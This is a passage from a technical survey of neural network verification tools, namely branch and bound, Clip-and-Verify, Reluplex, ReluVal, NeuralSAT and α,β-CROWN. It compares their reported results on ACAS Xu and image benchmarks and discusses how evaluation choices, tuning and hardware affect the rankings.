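a1 + a2 ≤ 1

This is the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive" written as an inequality. It also tightens the relaxation of the other cases. The mixed-integer encoding has h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h2 ≤ 2·a2, so with the cut y ≤ 2(a1 + a2) ≤ 2, and nothing remains to check. The cut excludes some real inputs, such as (1, 0), but only those in a case the verifier has already proved safe. Such cuts give branch and bound some of the benefit of clause learning.

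### Other activation functions

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, but no single split does this for a sigmoid or a tanh. CROWN can still enclose these functions between lines, using tangents and chords of the curve. Each split only makes the lines fit more closely, so the search may have to split the same neuron repeatedly.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which chooses both which neuron to split and where to split it. It computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table, so the verifier doesn't have to search for them each time. To choose the neuron, it uses linear bounds to estimate the gain from each split. GenBaB also handles computations other than ordinary networks, including a problem in managing power flow in an electricity grid.

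### Clip-and-Verify

β-CROWN can in principle tighten the bounds of every hidden neuron after each split. *Clip-and-Verify* explains that existing implementations do not do this, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. On one network with three hidden layers, recomputing the bounds could take 10 seconds per case. The verifiers instead kept the neuron bounds from the start of the search and optimised only the output bound. This means they lost much of α-CROWN's advantage over linear programs once they began splitting.

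Clip-and-Verify updates the neuron bounds without a new backward pass. It reuses the linear functions that bound propagation has already computed and maximises or minimises them over a smaller set of inputs. The constraints that define this set come from splits or from the condition a counterexample must satisfy.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains every input satisfying a constraint. On the box with x1 between 0.5 and 1, making neuron 1 inactive adds the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which lowers the upper limit of x2 from 1 to −0.5. Recomputing z2 over the new box is enough to show that neuron 2 is active. On the full square, the same constraint removes half the inputs but leaves the box unchanged, because the remaining triangle still touches all four sides.

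Complete clipping uses the constraint directly when it computes a neuron's bounds. If a neuron in a later layer has the upper bound 2·x1 + x2, its maximum over the full square is 3. Subtracting the constraint with a multiplier of 1 leaves x1, so the maximum under the constraint is 1. For a single constraint, the best multiplier is either zero or a value at which one input's coefficient becomes zero, so the method can sort these values and find the best one exactly. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Both kinds of clipping run on a GPU, and the paper reports up to 96 per cent fewer cases.

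The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these methods and won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Its developers say in the paper by Kaulen and colleagues that the 2025 version used Clip-and-Verify for both input and neuron splits. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with α-CROWN providing the neuron bounds.

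## What the tools' authors measured

Developers of a new verifier usually publish a comparison with older ones on instances they select themselves. Many of these comparisons use ACAS Xu, so results from different papers sometimes cover the same properties.

### The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties

The ACAS Xu system describes an encounter by seven quantities. The networks' developers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of two of these, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories, with the lowest score indicating the best one.

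Katz and colleagues defined ten properties. In the first, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500. These are all ten, with Reluplex's results:

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 |
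| 2 | Same inputs: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best | 42 | All proved | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: "clear of conflict" is not the best | 42 | All proved | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 19,355 |
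| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 19,944 |

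Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 instances in about ten days of running time, proving 130 and reporting counterexamples for 36. Katz and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

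Larger input sets took much longer. Property 7, which timed out, allows every angle and almost the full range of distances and speeds. In a separate robustness test, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs altered the advisory at one point. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds.

### Reluplex against general solvers

Katz and colleagues' eight test queries for general solvers each asked whether an output of one of two arbitrarily chosen networks could reach a given value. Besides Gurobi, they ran four SMT solvers, with a limit of four hours per query:

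| Solver | Solved, out of 8 | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

They attribute the SMT solvers' results to the solvers' use of exact arithmetic and lack of built-in ReLU support. This is good evidence that a general SMT solver needs some adaptation to handle these networks.

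The comparison with Gurobi is weaker. Katz and colleagues encoded the queries for Gurobi using one very large constant M. Gurobi might have solved more of the eight queries with tighter bounds like those in MIPVerify. All eight were satisfiable, so the experiment did not test how well any of the solvers could prove that a property holds.

### Sherlock against Reluplex

Dutta and colleagues did not use ACAS Xu and wrote that Reluplex's test scenarios were not publicly available. Katz and colleagues wrote that they had put their implementation and experiments online.

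Sherlock's main test used 14 groups of 100 random networks, with a limit of 20 minutes each on a 23-core workstation. Sherlock found the output range for 953 of the 1,400 networks. Reluplex found it for 337, including ten that Sherlock could not solve.

Dutta and colleagues had to query Reluplex repeatedly to find each end of a range to within 0.01. Sherlock worked to a finer tolerance, but it was built to compute ranges. Many of Reluplex's failures were also errors rather than timeouts. In one group of 100 networks, with only 5 per cent of the weights non-zero, Reluplex solved 3, each in less than two seconds. The other 97 were probably no harder, so the low count is most likely due to faults in Reluplex, which was a prototype.

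Six trained networks with two inputs gave a clearer result. With a one-hour limit on a laptop, Sherlock finished all six, the slowest in under ten minutes. Reluplex finished only the two smallest, which had one hidden layer of 100 and 200 neurons:

| Hidden layers | Sherlock | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | Timed out |
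| 1 × 500 | 7.6 s | Timed out |
| 1 × 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | Timed out |
| 6 × 250 | 9 min 48 s | Timed out |

### ReluVal against Reluplex

ReluVal's developers used the ACAS Xu properties and added five of their own. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports that ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen, with an average speed-up of 200 times. The speed-ups ranged from almost none on property 2 to 4,729 times on property 6 and 24,580 times, the largest figure, on one of the added properties.

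ReluVal's advantage is much smaller when measured by total running time. Over the ten original properties, Reluplex took about 1.13 million seconds and ReluVal about 176,500, a ratio of 6.4. The true ratio is higher because Reluplex timed out on some instances. ReluVal spent two-thirds of its time on property 2.

ReluVal can also check many input boxes in parallel, and its developers ran it on a server with 16 cores. They present parallelism as an advantage over Reluplex, but some of the speed-up may come from the extra cores.

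ReluVal's developers left two networks out of the comparison on property 2 because rounding errors had caused Reluplex to report false counterexamples for them. If both were among the 35 violations in the original Reluplex paper, the correct number is 33. Running the networks on the reported inputs with enough precision would have exposed the mistake. ReluVal avoids this kind of error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

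The developers' ablations, which tested individual parts of ReluVal, give better evidence of why it is fast. Passing linear expressions through the layers, instead of plain intervals, reduced running time by 99.99 per cent. Using gradients to choose which input to split, instead of taking the inputs in turn, reduced it by up to 96 per cent. Finding inputs that can only push the output in one direction, and checking only the two ends of their range, reduced it by 17 per cent.

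### The same properties across several papers

Properties 1 and 3 appear in enough papers to set the times side by side:

| Verifier | Who ran it | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Its developers | 394,517 s, 41 of 45 networks | 28,156 s, 42 of 42 |
| Reluplex | ReluVal's developers | Over 443,560 s, with timeouts | 35,040 s, 42 of 42 |
| ReluVal | Its developers | 14,603 s, 45 of 45 | 19,019 s, 42 of 42 |
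| Face lattices | Yang and colleagues | About 31,000 s, 45 of 45 | – |
| NNV, exact mode | Yang and colleagues | 14 of 45 within five hours each | 45 of 45 within five hours each |

Reluplex took 24 per cent longer on property 3 when ReluVal's developers ran it than in its own paper. On five other properties that it finished in both sets of tests, it took between 12 and 22 per cent longer. Differences of this size between two papers may therefore come from the machines or settings.

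Which property is harder to verify depends on the method. Reluplex took 14 times as long on property 1 as on property 3, but ReluVal took less time on property 1 than on property 3. A developer could make either tool look better by reporting only the property that favours it.

Later tools reduced these times to seconds. *Clip-and-Verify* reproduces figures from the competition reports showing that nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu instances in a total of 213 seconds in 2021. Reluplex's 130 proofs had taken about 755,000 seconds. The two sets of instances overlap but are not identical, and nnenum had newer hardware and could use several cores. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum solves its linear programs with GLPK, the open-source solver on which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, so a better LP solver does not explain the difference.

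NNV also uses star sets, but it proved only 70 of the competition's instances, in 2,631 seconds. The rest of a tool's method, such as trying fast enclosures before splitting a set, evidently matters more than the use of star sets.

### NeuralSAT against α,β-CROWN

By 2024, α,β-CROWN was the leading verifier. Duong and colleagues reported that VeriStable, their extension of NeuralSAT, outperformed both α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB on MNIST and CIFAR image classifiers. That year's competition provided an independent test. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), NeuralSAT's entry had gained VeriStable's main additions (neuron stability, parallel search and restarts). It came second with 1,113.1 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,200.

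VeriStable's earlier result did not extend to the broader set of networks and properties in the competition. This does not show that the earlier result was wrong, because the competition did not repeat VeriStable's experiments. In *NeuralSAT*, a 2025 tool paper, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer make the narrower claim that the 2024 version was competitive with α,β-CROWN on fully connected networks.

They then tested a newer version on twelve of the 2024 competition's benchmarks, using a 64-core processor and an RTX 4090 graphics card. They set the limit at 500 seconds per instance because this gave scores similar to the competition's. The text mentions 2,058 properties, but the percentages in the results imply about 2,567 instances. Adding up the results for each benchmark gives these totals:

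| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned | 1,298 | 982 | 2,280 |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 version | 1,296 | 981 | 2,277 |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 version | 1,201 | 973 | 2,174 |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 | 1,846 |

A difference of three instances is too small to rank the two best tools. Switching α,β-CROWN from tuned to default settings made a far larger difference. The number of instances it solved fell from all 186 to 113 on the ACAS Xu benchmark, and from 98 to none on Meta Room. A developer who compared a new tool with α,β-CROWN run without a configuration file could therefore report a large improvement without having a better algorithm.

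Duong and colleagues present it as an advantage that NeuralSAT used the same settings for every benchmark, whereas the α,β-CROWN team adjusted ten parameters per benchmark on average. Fixed settings are convenient for users. But the NeuralSAT team had improved its tool after seeing how it performed on these benchmarks, so the results do not show how either tool would perform on unfamiliar ones.

Comparing the two versions of NeuralSAT shows the effect of those improvements. One improvement handles networks with many outputs by processing several output constraints together, using looser bounds that need less memory. With it, the number of proofs rose from 98 to 122 on Cifar100 and from 102 to 139 on Tiny ImageNet, two sets of image classifiers. The other tries a mixed-integer solver first on small fully connected networks, which raised the number of solved instances from 1,018 to 1,059 on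 Safe NLP, a language-processing benchmark.

### Clip-and-Verify: fewer cases, but not always less time

Clip-and-Verify extends α,β-CROWN, so its developers could measure the effect of clipping by switching it on and off. They first tested it on the three most challenging benchmarks among those that verifiers usually solve by splitting inputs: ACAS Xu, lsnc (the stability of neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems).

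| Benchmark | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million cases, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

The relaxed version here splits each case before clipping it, so each half gets its own smaller box. Clipping always reduced the number of cases, but the time did not fall in proportion. On lsnc, clipping cut the number of cases by 96 per cent but the time by only 27 per cent. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took 80 per cent longer, because each case needed more work. The times without clipping are from the 2024 competition report, so different hardware may account for part of the change in time. The number of cases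 depends much less on hardware.

Across these three benchmarks, clipping added only one proof, on ACAS Xu. It made more difference on harder control problems, where the developers allowed three days per problem. For one model of a two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN ran out of time without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. With a larger set of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

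Complete clipping avoids an external LP solver. The developers tested that choice separately by replacing complete clipping with Gurobi and stopping after ten iterations. Each round took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi and 0.0028 seconds with complete clipping, and the average error of the bounds was about the same.

For networks with many inputs, which verifiers split by neuron, they ran two existing methods on their own hardware, each with and without clipping. BICCOS is the method that derives cutting planes from closed cases. The table gives the number of instances proved:

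| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping helped in all eight comparisons. Each pair used the same hardware and underlying method, so the results are strong evidence that clipping caused the gain. The average times are harder to interpret because they cover only instances that a method proved. On oval22, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the average from 32 to 46 seconds, perhaps because the extra instances it proved were difficult.

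*Clip-and-Verify* and the 2025 NeuralSAT paper both report results on the last two benchmarks, but comparing their figures can mislead because the time limits and machines differed. NeuralSAT proved 122 and 139 instances with a 500-second limit, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135 with a 100-second limit. When Duong and colleagues ran NeuralSAT and a tuned version of α,β-CROWN on the same machine, α,β-CROWN proved one more instance on each benchmark.

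## What the comparative surveys found

A comparative study runs several verifiers on the same instances under the same limits. This rules out differences in hardware and test cases as explanations for the results, but the study's design can still affect them. Bunel and colleagues compared older solvers with their own verifiers. Liu and colleagues reimplemented every method in one programming language. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran public tools with their default settings.

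### Older solvers against branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* compared solvers on three sets of instances, and Bunel and colleagues later extended the comparison to six. Each solver had one processor core, 20 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of two hours per instance, or one hour on the two larger image networks. If a solver reported a violation without supplying an input that broke the property, the instance counted as unsolved.

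| Data set | Instances | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | Small network that predicts vehicle collisions | Most solvers finished in about 10 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | BaBSB 98.4%, Reluplex 79.3% |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | Digit networks of varying size and depth | No solver above 50% in the 2018 tests |
| Reduced Robust MNIST | 1,200 | Image network, 1,226 ReLUs | BaBSR ahead, except on the hardest instances |
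| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | Image network, 4,804 ReLUs | BaBSR ahead |
| TwinStream | 81 | Synthetic, with strongly correlated neurons | Mixed-integer solver ahead |

On ACAS Xu, Reluplex did best among the existing solvers, solving 149 instances in two hours. BaBSB, which splits inputs, solved 185 within one hour and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. However, Reluplex and Planet solved their linear programs with GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi. Bunel and colleagues warn about this difference but do not measure its effect.

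The study also considered false and true properties separately. Planet solved none of the false ACAS Xu properties, presumably because it doesn't search for a counterexample early, while branch and bound solved most of them quickly.

### What explained the gap on ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues compared variants of branch and bound to find out which parts mattered. BaB always halves the longest side of the input box. BaBSB differs only in choosing the split it estimates will improve the bound most, which cut the number of cases by about a factor of ten. A third variant, reluBaB, splits neurons without any heuristic and performed about as well as BaB, so on five-input networks the choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons made little difference by itself.

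reluBaB's large lead over Planet has been attributed to its tighter bounds, since it recomputes every neuron's bounds after each split and Planet does not. Tighter bounds may not explain the whole lead, however, because reluBaB also had a faster LP solver and looked for counterexamples by sampling.

Recomputing bounds takes time. On 20 of the ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each case, Reluplex 0.30 seconds and Planet 0.0015 seconds. Planet could therefore check about 1,200 cases in the time BaBSB took to check one, enough for roughly ten more levels of splitting. It still solved fewer properties than BaBSB.

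Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, showed the same dependence on bounds. In the MIPplanet variant, it used neuron bounds from Planet's linear programs. It was much slower on ACAS Xu when the bounds came from interval arithmetic instead.

In the 2018 tests, rounding errors also caused some mixed-integer variants to report false counterexamples on CollisionDetection, whose properties can hold or fail by a tiny margin. These variants checked only whether an output of zero or below was possible, and stopped at the first solution. MIPplanet avoided the problem by minimising the output and stopping only when it became negative.

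### Image networks and correlated neurons

Results on ACAS Xu did not carry over to images. Bunel and colleagues first tested the methods on properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, giving the other methods the same time limit. Reluplex, Planet, reluBaB and Neurify solved none of them, and BaBSB solved only some. Only BaBSR and ERAN matched or beat MIPplanet. The selection favoured MIPplanet because it excluded properties that were easy for another method but hard for a mixed-integer solver.

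Bunel and colleagues then ran the three remaining methods on all the properties. BaBSR, which splits the neuron with the highest estimated gain, beat MIPplanet on the larger network. On the smaller one, its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. They suggest that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. Solving a linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network but several seconds on the larger one, so BaBSR may have run out of time there before its estimates deteriorated.

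MIPplanet did best on TwinStream. BaBSR's estimates treat each neuron separately, so they are of little use on TwinStream, where neurons are strongly correlated. BaBSRL, a version of BaBSR that uses linear programs to tighten the bounds of one layer after each split, did better than BaBSR. Every TwinStream property is true, but Reluplex reported violations for several, and the counterexample check caught these errors.

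In PCAMNIST, Bunel and colleagues changed one feature of a digit network at a time. Instances became harder with more inputs, wider layers and a smaller margin between the true output and the limit. Most solvers slowed down on the same instances, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the problem itself. This evidence is limited because it comes from only 27 networks.

### The sets that each method accepts

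Liu and colleagues group verifiers into three families. Reachability methods pass a set of inputs through the layers. Optimisation methods represent the network as a set of constraints and look for a counterexample or a bound. Search methods divide the problem into cases and apply reachability or optimisation to each one.

Many of these methods accept only certain kinds of specification. The table combines the survey's list of accepted sets with its results on one ACAS Xu instance, which had a limit of 24 hours:

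| Method | Approach | Input set | Permitted outputs | Complete | ACAS Xu result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExactReach | Exact polytopes | Polytope | Bounded polytope | Yes | Timed out |
| Ai2 | Simpler enclosing shapes | Polytope | Bounded polytope | No | Timed out |
| MaxSens | Grid of small input cells | Polytope | Bounded polytope | No | "Violated", 0.44 s |
| NSVerify | Mixed-integer program | Box | Complement of a polytope | Yes | Timed out |
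| MIPVerify | Mixed-integer program with neuron bounds | Box | Complement of a polytope | Yes | Timed out |
| ILP | Linear programs on one linear region | Box | Complement of a polytope | No | Unknown, 0.013 s |
| Duality | Dual relaxation | Box with equal sides | Half-space | No | Holds, 0.053 s |
| ConvDual | Dual bound without optimisation | Box with equal sides | Half-space | No | Holds, 0.0004 s |
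| Certify | Semidefinite relaxation, one hidden layer | Box with equal sides | Half-space | No | – |
| Fast-Lin | Layer-by-layer linear bounds | Box | Half-space | No | Timed out |
| Fast-Lip | Bounds on the gradient | Box | Half-space | No | Timed out |
| ReluVal | Linear expressions, input splits | Box | Box | Not guaranteed | Unknown, 0.023 s |
| Neurify | Tighter linear expressions, neuron splits | Bounded polytope | Polytope | Not guaranteed | – |
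| DLV | Layer-by-layer search | Box | Interval, one output | No | – |
| Sherlock | Local search, mixed-integer queries | Box | Interval, one output | No | – |
| BaB | Branch and bound | Box | Interval, one output | No | – |
| Planet | SAT search, linear programs | Box | Complement of a polytope | Yes | Timed out |
| Reluplex | Simplex with ReLU splits | Box | Complement of a polytope | Yes | Holds, 2,911 s |

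Several methods require the forbidden outputs to form a convex polytope. They therefore need nine queries to verify a digit classifier's robustness, while ExactReach needs one.

Some entries describe the Julia code rather than the original tool. For example, DLV's original implementation is complete but may be unsound, while the Julia version is sound but incomplete. Liu and colleagues count Sherlock and BaB as incomplete. Both stop once they know the output range to within a tolerance, so a limit that falls inside the tolerance stays undecided. Bunel and colleagues call branch and bound complete because their version can test the sign of the output directly.

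The survey lists both a timeout and "holds" for Planet, so the entry is unclear. Its discussion includes Planet among the methods that timed out.

### What the Julia versions equalise and what they lose

Liu and colleagues wrote all their versions of the methods in Julia, so no method gains from a faster programming language or a better parser. The shared code also lets a reader see how two algorithms differ. But Liu and colleagues favoured readability over speed, and some of their versions lack features that made the originals effective.

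The Julia version of Planet checks for conflicts only after the SAT solver has assigned a phase to every neuron, whereas the original also checks partial assignments. On the worked network, the Julia version must assign phases to both neurons before it can reject "neuron 1 inactive". In a network of 300 ReLUs, it may assign hundreds of phases before it detects that the first few conflict.

The Julia version of Reluplex omits the original's tableau and repairs. It solves a linear program, finds the first neuron that violates its ReLU constraint and immediately splits on that neuron. Omitting repairs loses nothing on the worked network, where they make no progress, and the Julia version proves y ≤ 2.5 with three final cases. On a large network, splitting on every violated neuron as soon as it is found removes Reluplex's main advantage.

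The ACAS Xu instance was an easier version of property 10, with three of the five inputs fixed. The original ReluVal had proved the full property, but the Julia version returned "unknown" on this easier one. The Julia version of MIPVerify timed out after 24 hours. It computes neuron bounds using only interval arithmetic, whereas the original tightens them with linear programs. Fast-Lin also timed out, although it computes bounds the same way as ConvDual, which finished in less than a millisecond. The delay must come from the rest of Fast-Lin's procedure or from its code.

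ConvDual's result is also less impressive than it looks, because methods that could not express the full requirement checked only whether "clear of conflict" scored lower than one other advisory, instead of all four. Reluplex took 49 minutes on the same comparison, which a loose bound was enough to settle without a complete search.

On a toy network with four hidden neurons, Reluplex took 0.0014 seconds, ExactReach 56 seconds and Ai2 251 seconds. Four neurons have only 16 combinations of active and inactive states, so most of the time ExactReach and Ai2 took was probably overhead in their software for handling polytopes.

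Liu and colleagues also ran 150 robustness instances on three digit classifiers, with a time limit of 2,500 seconds each. Planet, Reluplex, ReluVal and ExactReach finished none. Among the other methods, those that confirmed more of the true properties generally took longer, with differences of up to several orders of magnitude. The survey reports times for the reachability methods separately because they checked all nine comparisons between digits, while the others checked only one.

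### How tight the bounds were

A separate test in the survey measured bounds on individual neurons. Liu and colleagues used two networks, each with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, and found the exact range of every neuron with a mixed-integer solver. They then compared seven faster methods, listed here roughly from tightest to loosest:

| Method | Digit network, milliseconds | Random network, milliseconds |
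|---|---|---|
| Planet's linear programs | 30,100 | 2,300 |
| The same, starting from zonotope bounds | 22,200 | 1,500 |
| Zonotopes | 8.7 | 0.055 |
| ConvDual | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Neurify's linear bounds | 64,000 | 24 |
| ReluVal's linear expressions | 135 | 0.20 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.097 | 0.018 |

Starting Planet with better initial bounds saved time but did not tighten its final bounds. Zonotopes and ConvDual gave identical bounds, which surprised Liu and colleagues. The bounds probably match because both methods enclose each unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines.

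On the digit network, ConvDual was about 27,000 times as fast as Planet's linear programs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Neurify's time on that network may be due to how the Julia version handles polytopes. They also caution that two networks are too few for a general ranking.

### DNNV: translating instances between tools

Running the original tools avoids what is lost by rewriting them, but each tool takes input in a different format. Katz and colleagues, for example, stored the ACAS Xu networks in Reluplex's own format and wrote the properties into the solver's code. Other researchers had to translate both before using them.

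*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) automates this work for 13 verifiers. The framework takes a network in the widely used ONNX file format and a property written in a small language based on Python. It translates both for the chosen verifier, runs the verifier and reports the answer in a standard form. It also checks any counterexample by running the network on it.

Translation alone is not enough if a verifier does not support part of the network or the form of the property. DNNV therefore replaces unsupported layers with equivalent ones. Batch normalisation, for instance, rescales and shifts a layer's values. If the layer before it computes Wx + b, the two steps together are

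s(Wx + b) + t = (sW)x + (sb + t)

where s is the scale and t the shift. One ordinary layer with new weights and biases gives the same result.

DNNV also converts properties into forms that each verifier accepts. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier that must score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever it labels an image a coat. MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, so DNNV adds layers that classify each output as a violation or not, and MIPVerify checks whether that label can change. DNNV splits some properties into several queries. With these changes, the share of existing benchmarks that the verifiers could handle rose from 30 to 74 per cent.

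### Eight tools on 79 networks

In the chapter *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König ran five verifiers that need only a CPU through DNNV, and three that use a GPU directly, without DNNV. The chapter covers 41 MNIST classifiers and 38 classifiers for CIFAR's small colour images, all from earlier verification papers. For each network, the verifiers had to decide whether each of 100 images kept its label when every pixel could change by up to 0.012. Each query had one CPU core and one hour. The tests used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

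The total number of solved instances does not show whether a tool adds anything to the others. König therefore also reports two measures of contribution. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is

s(V) − s(V without v)

The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of instances that only v solves. This measure can be misleading when two tools are similar. If two tools solve the same ten instances and no other tool does, each has a marginal contribution of zero, even though a user needs one of them to solve those instances.

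The Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the members of a group, corrects for this. Suppose the n verifiers are added to a collection one at a time. The Shapley value of v is the number of newly solved instances it brings when it joins, averaged over all n! possible orders. This is equivalent to giving each solved instance one point and splitting that point equally among the verifiers that solve it, so the two identical tools would get five points each.

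These are the results on ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 instances for each type of image. König calculated the contributions separately for CPU and GPU tools:

| Verifier | MNIST solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value | CIFAR solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
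| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

VeriNet combines linear bounds with a gradient-based search for counterexamples, and BaDNB is a GPU-based method developed from Bunel and colleagues' branch and bound. The results for α,β-CROWN show why marginal contribution and Shapley value are both useful. It solved the most MNIST instances and has the highest Shapley value in the group, but its marginal contribution is zero because each of those instances was also solved by at least one other GPU tool.

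### How far the best tools complement each other

König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that none dominates. The table supports this most clearly in that the leading tool changed with the data set. Among the CPU tools, VeriNet led on MNIST and Neurify on CIFAR. Among the GPU tools, α,β-CROWN led on MNIST and BaDNB on CIFAR.

Within a single data set, the effect is smaller. König reports that Neurify provided 25 per cent of the total marginal contribution of CPU tools on MNIST, but this was only 26 instances. VeriNet alone solved 94 per cent of the MNIST instances that any CPU tool could solve, and BaDNB solved 99 per cent of the CIFAR instances that any GPU tool could solve. Splitting the hour equally between nnenum and VeriNet raised the number of solved MNIST instances from 1,799 to 1,817. On CIFAR, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 instances, compared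 with 915 for Neurify alone.

The two data sets also tested different abilities. Of the instances that at least one CPU tool solved, 91 per cent of those from MNIST were proofs and 97 per cent of those from CIFAR were counterexamples. Neurify's and BaDNB's leads on CIFAR are therefore weak evidence of which tool is better at proving robustness on colour images.

The set-up also affected the ranking. Many of the networks that Neurify failed on had an input format it could not read. DNNV contained an older version of VeriNet. With only a single core, nnenum could not explore saved cases in parallel, and the CPU tools had only 3 gigabytes of memory. König kept the default settings because many users would do the same, but α,β-CROWN's results elsewhere have depended heavily on tuning.

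Another weakness of marginal contribution is that it rewards wrong proofs. König generally did not know the correct answer to an instance and counted the instance as solved if a tool returned any definite result. An unsound tool that "proves" a false property no other tool can settle therefore gains a full point on both measures.

Fewer tools supported other activation functions. VeriNet was the only CPU tool that supported tanh networks, and it solved 556 of 600 MNIST instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 of the same 600 with a GPU. For sigmoid networks, VeriNet solved 581 and α,β-CROWN solved 306, so a GPU did not guarantee a better result.

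### Simplex, Boolean search and geometry across the studies

Both earlier studies found that Reluplex could handle the five-input ACAS Xu networks but not images. The original Reluplex was the best existing solver in Bunel and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests, and the simplified Julia version was the only complete method that clearly finished Liu and colleagues' instance. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, solved 1,001 MNIST instances in König's tests. This shows that simplex-based verification can work on images, although VeriNet and nnenum each solved at least 75 per cent more instances than Marabou.

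The evidence on combining Boolean search with linear programming comes almost entirely from Planet, which was fast on CollisionDetection but solved no image instances in either of the earlier studies. König left Planet out, considering it superseded by branch and bound. None of the three studies tested NeuralSAT, so they do not show whether learned clauses help a verifier that also has fast bounds.

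The studies appear to disagree most about geometric methods. ExactReach finished nothing beyond the toy network, while nnenum nearly ranked first among the CPU tools on MNIST. This is probably because nnenum tries looser enclosures before it computes exact sets. Even so, nnenum solved only 76 CIFAR instances, possibly because of the memory limit or because a CIFAR image has about four times as many input values as an MNIST digit.

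Results for mixed-integer programming also conflicted. MIPplanet was competitive on most of Bunel and colleagues' data sets, but the Julia implementation of MIPVerify could not finish one simplified ACAS Xu instance in a day. Weak neuron bounds are the likely cause, since they also slowed Bunel and colleagues' mixed-integer solver when they tested it with interval bounds.

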